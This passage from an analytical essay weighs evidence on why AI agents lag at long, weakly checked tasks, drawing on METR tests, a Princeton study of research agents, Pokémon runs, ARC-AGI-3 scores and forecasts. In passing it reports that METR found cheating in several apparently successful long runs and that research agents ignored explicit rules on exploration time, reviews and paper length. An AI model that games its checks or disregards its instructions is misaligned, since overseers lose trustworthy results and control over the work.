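Wider progress in 2025 fits this pattern. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe reasoning models as a major advance, particularly where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and the autumn. Most of the improvement didn't need larger training runs, and developers had added RL, so training on more text is an unlikely cause. However, progress is easiest to measure on questions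 with definite answers, so equal progress elsewhere might have gone unnoticed.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR tried to measure some of that less visible progress. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of judgment relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

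Designing an evaluation is an example of work with slow feedback. A proposed test may sound sensible but turn out to be too easy, or measure something other than what its designer intended, and often nobody finds out until they have built it and run several models on it. METR's result would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human proposals that its staff reject, since many first ideas for a test are probably unusable, whoever proposes them.

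The newest models are improving at this. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently reach that bar without being good enough for METR's researchers to use.

The philosophy test differs because people's ratings can serve as an answer key. Wei points out that preparing answers in advance can make a task easier to check. METR (2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. If models lack feedback, training on such ratings should raise their scores quickly, though they might just learn what the raters like.

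*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR used few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve. Matt Putz of METR said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The two tests are good evidence that models still fall short, but they do little to show that progress is slower than in coding, since moving from clearly below the bar to barely above it in a year could be fast.

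### Six days to answer a research question

Narayanan's group at Princeton and collaborators, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested agents' judgment over a longer period. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down each paper's main research questions, then gave the questions to agents running on leading models. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to write its own paper.

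Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and unambiguously rejected both. They had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which approaches were likely to work.

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick trials on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both agents finished hours early, with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could monitor their spending and had been told to use the money.

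The agents also used AI reviewers to get feedback on their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be.

Weak feedback explains some of these failures much better than others. Nobody can quickly judge whether an agent was right to abandon a promising idea, so developers have had little chance to train models to make that decision well. But the agents also got page counts and spending wrong, which a program can check instantly. The reviews they received were accurate enough to warn them about these errors, so they failed to use feedback they already had. A defender of the weak-feedback explanation can reply that using criticism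 well is itself a skill, and that models have rarely been rewarded for it on projects lasting several days.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that the method leaves a lot to the researchers' discretion. Kapoor and Narayanan are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress, so they recruited collaborators with different expectations. The team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

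One reader of the study pointed out that it tested a model and its harness together. The harness could partly affect how the system budgets time, calls in reviewers and decides when work is good enough. In earlier experiments, separating managing from checking raised scores with the same model, so a better harness might have prevented some of these failures. It is less likely to have given the model better ideas about which results were worth pursuing.

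### Is length or weak checking the problem?

Many long tasks end in a clear check, and many short ones don't. Sorting the evidence by both shows how much each seems to matter:

| | Clear check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Repairing one fault: over 80% on SWE-bench Verified | Scoring a philosophical argument: worse than people |
| Long task | Rebuilding complex programs that would take a person weeks: some successes | Answering a research question in six days: both papers rejected |

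AI systems do better on both short and long tasks when success can be clearly checked. Agents can sometimes do weeks of checkable work, while models fall short on a single argument that a person could read in minutes. If only task length mattered, we would expect the opposite. But these tasks differ in many other ways, and METR found cheating in several of the long runs that appeared successful.

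But weak checking can't explain why agents do worse as checkable tasks get longer. A program could score every task in METR's original set, as Witkin notes, yet success rates still fell steadily with task length. And among the kinds of work OpenAI measured, agents did worst at writing the code that runs finished models, even though a program can test much of that code for correctness and speed.

Karpathy's version explains this better than Wei's. Wei's second property concerns how long a check takes, and tests can judge a week's work in seconds. Karpathy also requires that the AI can make many attempts, which is difficult if each one takes a week. The theory of delayed reward also shows that when a result arrives late, even a clear one, it is harder to work out which decision caused it. On METR's longer tasks, the agent may therefore have lacked frequent feedback in training, even though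 the tasks end with a clear check.

Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, notes that checks can exist for parts of a problem as well as for the whole, and that an agent can benefit from devising them as it works. In the login example, before changing anything else, the agent could write a test that runs the nightly backup. This works if the agent can tell which parts matter. A test of the backup would be useless if the agent had misunderstood what the release was for.

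Longer tasks are also more likely to contain something that nobody can check. If each part of a project has a 5% chance of lacking a clear check, a project with 20 parts has only a 36% chance of having a clear check for every part. Lee observes that in real workplaces, goals may change during the work and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. So some of the trouble agents seem to have with long tasks may come from the parts that can't be checked.

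Even a small uncheckable part can hold up a whole project. Kirgis and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, to AI research. If agents do a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do 80% of a project a hundred times faster, but people still have to choose the direction and judge the results at their usual speed, the whole project gets done less than five times faster.

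### Where data and evolution come back in

A defender of the data explanation can accept most of this by counting practice as data. AlphaGo Zero's games became its training data, and Patel's own examples included simulated walking. On this reading, a checker turns computing power into useful examples, so the feedback explanation is a refinement of the data explanation.

The answer affects what developers should do. If agents mainly lack records of long projects, developers should record more people at work. If agents mainly lack feedback, developers should build better tests or pay experts to judge agents' attempts. Go and fiction both suggest that records alone won't produce excellent work, although they may be enough for competent imitation.

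In most fields, a model still needs to train on stored data before it can learn from feedback. A model that had never seen mathematics would not write a valid proof of a hard theorem by luck, so Lean would reject every attempt and the model would learn almost nothing. This agrees with Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments on arithmetic.

Feedback could also be part of the evolutionary explanation. People often work for months before anyone tells them how they are doing, so they need an earlier warning when an approach is failing. If Sutskever is right that emotions act as a value function, evolution may have given people internal feedback instead of a special ability to plan. The agents at Princeton had criticism of their work in writing, but it didn't lead them to change their approach.

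Evolution can't have supplied all of that feedback. A feeling of unease may make a researcher reconsider, but they can't learn from it which new evaluation METR would find useful. Researchers learn such things over years from supervisors' comments, rejected papers and failed experiments. Records of those comments, rejections and failures, matched to the work they were about, would give agents both data and feedback, but most are probably in private emails and unpublished reviews.

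## Whose predictions have held up?

People can fit each explanation of the lag to almost any result after the fact, so forecasts made beforehand are a fairer test. In their early 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett disagreed about how soon AI would acquire agency. Much of the evidence that Erdil said would change his view now exists.

### Would agency be the next ability to fall?

Barnett described AI progress as fields falling one after another: games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s, natural language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. Barnett thought agency might at some point "fall as quickly as natural language processing and mathematics fell", and reasoned that if only three or four fields were left, AI might be 10 to 15 years away from being able to do everything.

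Erdil agreed that AI would probably master another ability as important as mathematics before the end of the decade, but said, "My guess is probably not agency." Erdil thought it might instead be the use of very long texts, or genuine multimodality, meaning skill with images and other non-text material. Erdil noted that the computing power behind AI had grown about a billionfold while AI mastered Barnett's three fields, and that this pace couldn't continue. Erdil also doubted that only a few abilities were missing, because whenever AI mastered one, another weakness turned out to be holding it back.

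Erdil had no clear trend in agency to extrapolate, and so reasoned from evolution's long head start in developing it. Clear, rapid improvement on an agency benchmark that Erdil could trust would change that view, as would a sudden improvement at Pokémon games, especially games whose walkthroughs the models didn't know.

Erdil had already been too pessimistic about mathematics in November 2023, expecting AI to take about twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as seemed likely by 2025. Erdil also thought then that AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away, and by 2025 had cut that to 30. The error about mathematics favours neither explanation, since under both, mathematics should come early. It isn't clear whether Erdil or Barnett has changed position on agency since the podcast.

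### Pokémon with a walkthrough

In *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, two versions of the same 1990s game, the player navigates towns and caves while training a team of creatures to beat a series of opponents. In Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence*, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon says the game is appealing as a test because it shows how a model reasons, makes decisions and progresses towards a goal over a long period.

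| Model | Result | Help from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Finished *Blue* in May 2025, after 406 hours | A map, plus helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles |
| GPT-5 | Finished *Red* in 2025, in 6,470 steps | A different custom harness |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reached the last cave in *Red* after about 200,000 steps | Markings for walkable squares, and labels for people and items |
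| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months | Much the same |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished *Red* in May 2026 | Also a zoom tool, saved screenshots and longer sequences of button presses |

The step counts are a poor basis for comparing models, because one step can be a single button press or many, and nobody has run all the models in the same harness. Opus 4.6 spent months in the last cave, where it had to push boulders onto floor switches, because it either missed the switches or misidentified them as decoration. Opus 4.7 had better vision and recognised them.

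An agent's success can be due mostly to its harness. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes how Jev, a model that can't read the screen and only picks from a list of options, finished the game in September 2026. Whenever Jev got stuck, Claude Opus 5 changed the options or their wording, and the harness's change log has 474 entries. In another developer's first version, Jev chose the buttons itself and never left the starting town.

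Anthropic has since reported that Claude Fable 5 completed a Pokémon game from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids. The blogger and Pokémon fan qingze points out that Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps or attempts.

These runs meet the easier half of Erdil's Pokémon condition and lend some support to both explanations. The models had all been trained on walkthroughs, and Gemini got further than an early Claude model partly because it recalled that the way out of one city was behind a tree the player can cut down. But misperceiving the screen caused one of the longest delays, as Moravec might have predicted.

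### A Pokémon game without a guide

A test by qingze comes close to meeting the harder half of the condition. It used *The Brave Wanderer*, a fan-made game from January 2026 in which the player joins the villains of the official Pokémon series. Fable 5 had almost certainly not been trained on a guide to the game. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons. After 2,000 actions, qingze compared the result with an equally long run of the official game *Pokémon FireRed*.

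| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Share of the main story completed | About 10% | About 1% |
| Times the model wrote that it was "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 worked out the game's menus and combat by itself. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan, trained its creatures and won the rematch. But it navigated very badly. It once stood in front of a healing centre and walked on. About five hours later, a character gave it a task at that centre, and it went back to its starting base instead. It still hadn't worked out where the centre was when the run ended.

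The data explanation predicts this drop, since the model and harness were the same and the main difference was whether the model had learned about the game in training. But qingze acknowledges that the fan-made game also has harder mazes, and this was a single run. The evolutionary explanation also fits, because animals have been remembering places for a very long time. Either way, a player that takes almost nine hours to make an hour's progress and loses track of a town isn't yet competent in Erdil's sense.

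### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar games more systematically. The AI researcher François Chollet designed it to measure how well agents explore, infer a goal and plan when nobody tells them the rules. Its games avoid language and require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

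An agent has to be efficient as well as successful. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, its score on each level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1, where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25%. The organisers planned to stop agents at five times the human number, which would give any finished level at least 4%. Scores below 1% therefore mean that the early models finished hardly anything.

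The July scores below come from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal's (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
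| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. With these changes, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% at the highest setting in the standard harness.

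Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws attention to this gap and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. The headline overstates the harness's role. The memory features contain no advice about the games, unlike a harness that researchers built by hand for one game in an earlier test. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Even in the standard harness, the best score rose from under 1% to 81% in nine months. People reliably score above 90%, according to Alberto.

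ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with its memory features used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. The human players came from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. But the median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, and the people had no scratch pad, while Astra kept detailed notes. The action count also doesn't measure how much thinking went into each action.

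These results count against the evolutionary explanation. Animals have always had to work out unfamiliar situations, and Erdil expected progress in agency to be slow. Sutskever's argument that people learn from far less experience also looks weaker here, at least for a model that has already had a vast amount of training. A defender of the evolutionary explanation could reply that Astra turned each game into a compact algebra-like notation and planned in that, so it may have solved an evolutionarily old kind of problem with a recent skill. This method works only because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which ARC Prize itself gives as a limit of the test.

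The results test the data explanation less clearly. Models couldn't have memorised guides to games that ARC Prize kept private, but developers may have trained them on many similar puzzles. If so, the rise fits the data explanation's prediction. Otherwise, the models learned to explore by practising other things, which would be much more promising for agents in general.

In July, Alberto remarked that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year if one simply extended the trend line, as AI enthusiasts like to do. GPT-5.6 had just scored 7.8%, compared with 0.43% for a model three months older. With the developers' memory features, models reached saturation in September. The extrapolation didn't rely on a theory of why agents lag, so its success doesn't favour either explanation.

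### Has agency fallen?

Barnett's guess looks better than Erdil's so far. Models are now clearly and rapidly improving on two kinds of agency test, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons, and they can finish familiar Pokémon games. Erdil's proposed alternatives haven't clearly come first, since poor vision still caused most of the mistakes on Google's exam of easy questions.

But AI hasn't mastered agency the way it mastered language. Agents working alone still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them in October 2026. Erdil's forecast runs to the end of the decade, so it could still prove right. Barnett thought that within a few years AI might be able to keep a coherent picture of the world over a long period, but admitted that people had been saying so for some time. Fable 5's lost healing centre suggests that this problem remains.

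Erdil also expected that training ever larger models of the same kind wouldn't solve agency, and that developers would have to find a new method and then put far more computing power into it. This has held up well, as much of the improvement has since come from scaling up RL on manufactured tasks, although RL was already in use when Erdil said this. This progress supports the data explanation, because those tasks supply practice that the internet lacks.

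### Cotra's forecast lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted how long METR's 50% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because progress might have sped up. Cotra put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40.

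By 5 March, Cotra had abandoned those figures (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR, where Cotra now works, had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but was impressed that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

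METR's November estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months allows a rough check of Cotra's forecasts. At that rate, horizons would reach about 67 hours by the end of 2026 if we start from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, or about 96 hours if we start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February. Both figures are far above the 80th percentile of Cotra's original January forecast, which was clearly too slow. They are a little below the March revision, which may be slightly too fast.

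This favours the data explanation only modestly. METR's software tasks are the kind for which developers can most easily create practice tasks, so progress on them is weak evidence of how fast agency improves elsewhere.

Cotra also argued in the revision that time horizons may stop mattering once they reach a few weeks. A person debugging one failing test can't usefully hand parts of the job to others, because each action depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a managing agent might therefore split up a project of any size and give the pieces to other agents.

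Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that a list of tasks can't capture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, if Cotra is even partly right, agents don't need a separate, ancient ability to pursue a goal for a year, which somewhat weakens the evolutionary explanation.

### Forecasts that were too fast

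By one participant's account, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were clearly too optimistic in 2025 about how soon Claude would finish *Pokémon Red*. By February 2026 they mostly expected it to finish in May or June, and it finished in May. The earlier error is slight evidence for the evolutionary explanation, since difficulty with seeing and navigating caused much of the delay.

Forecasts based on METR's chart also overestimated what agents could do reliably in everyday work at OpenAI, as Naam pointed out. Neither explanation predicted that gap. OpenAI's programmers wanted help with code, which is recent in evolutionary terms and plentiful in training data, but the agents still weren't reliable.
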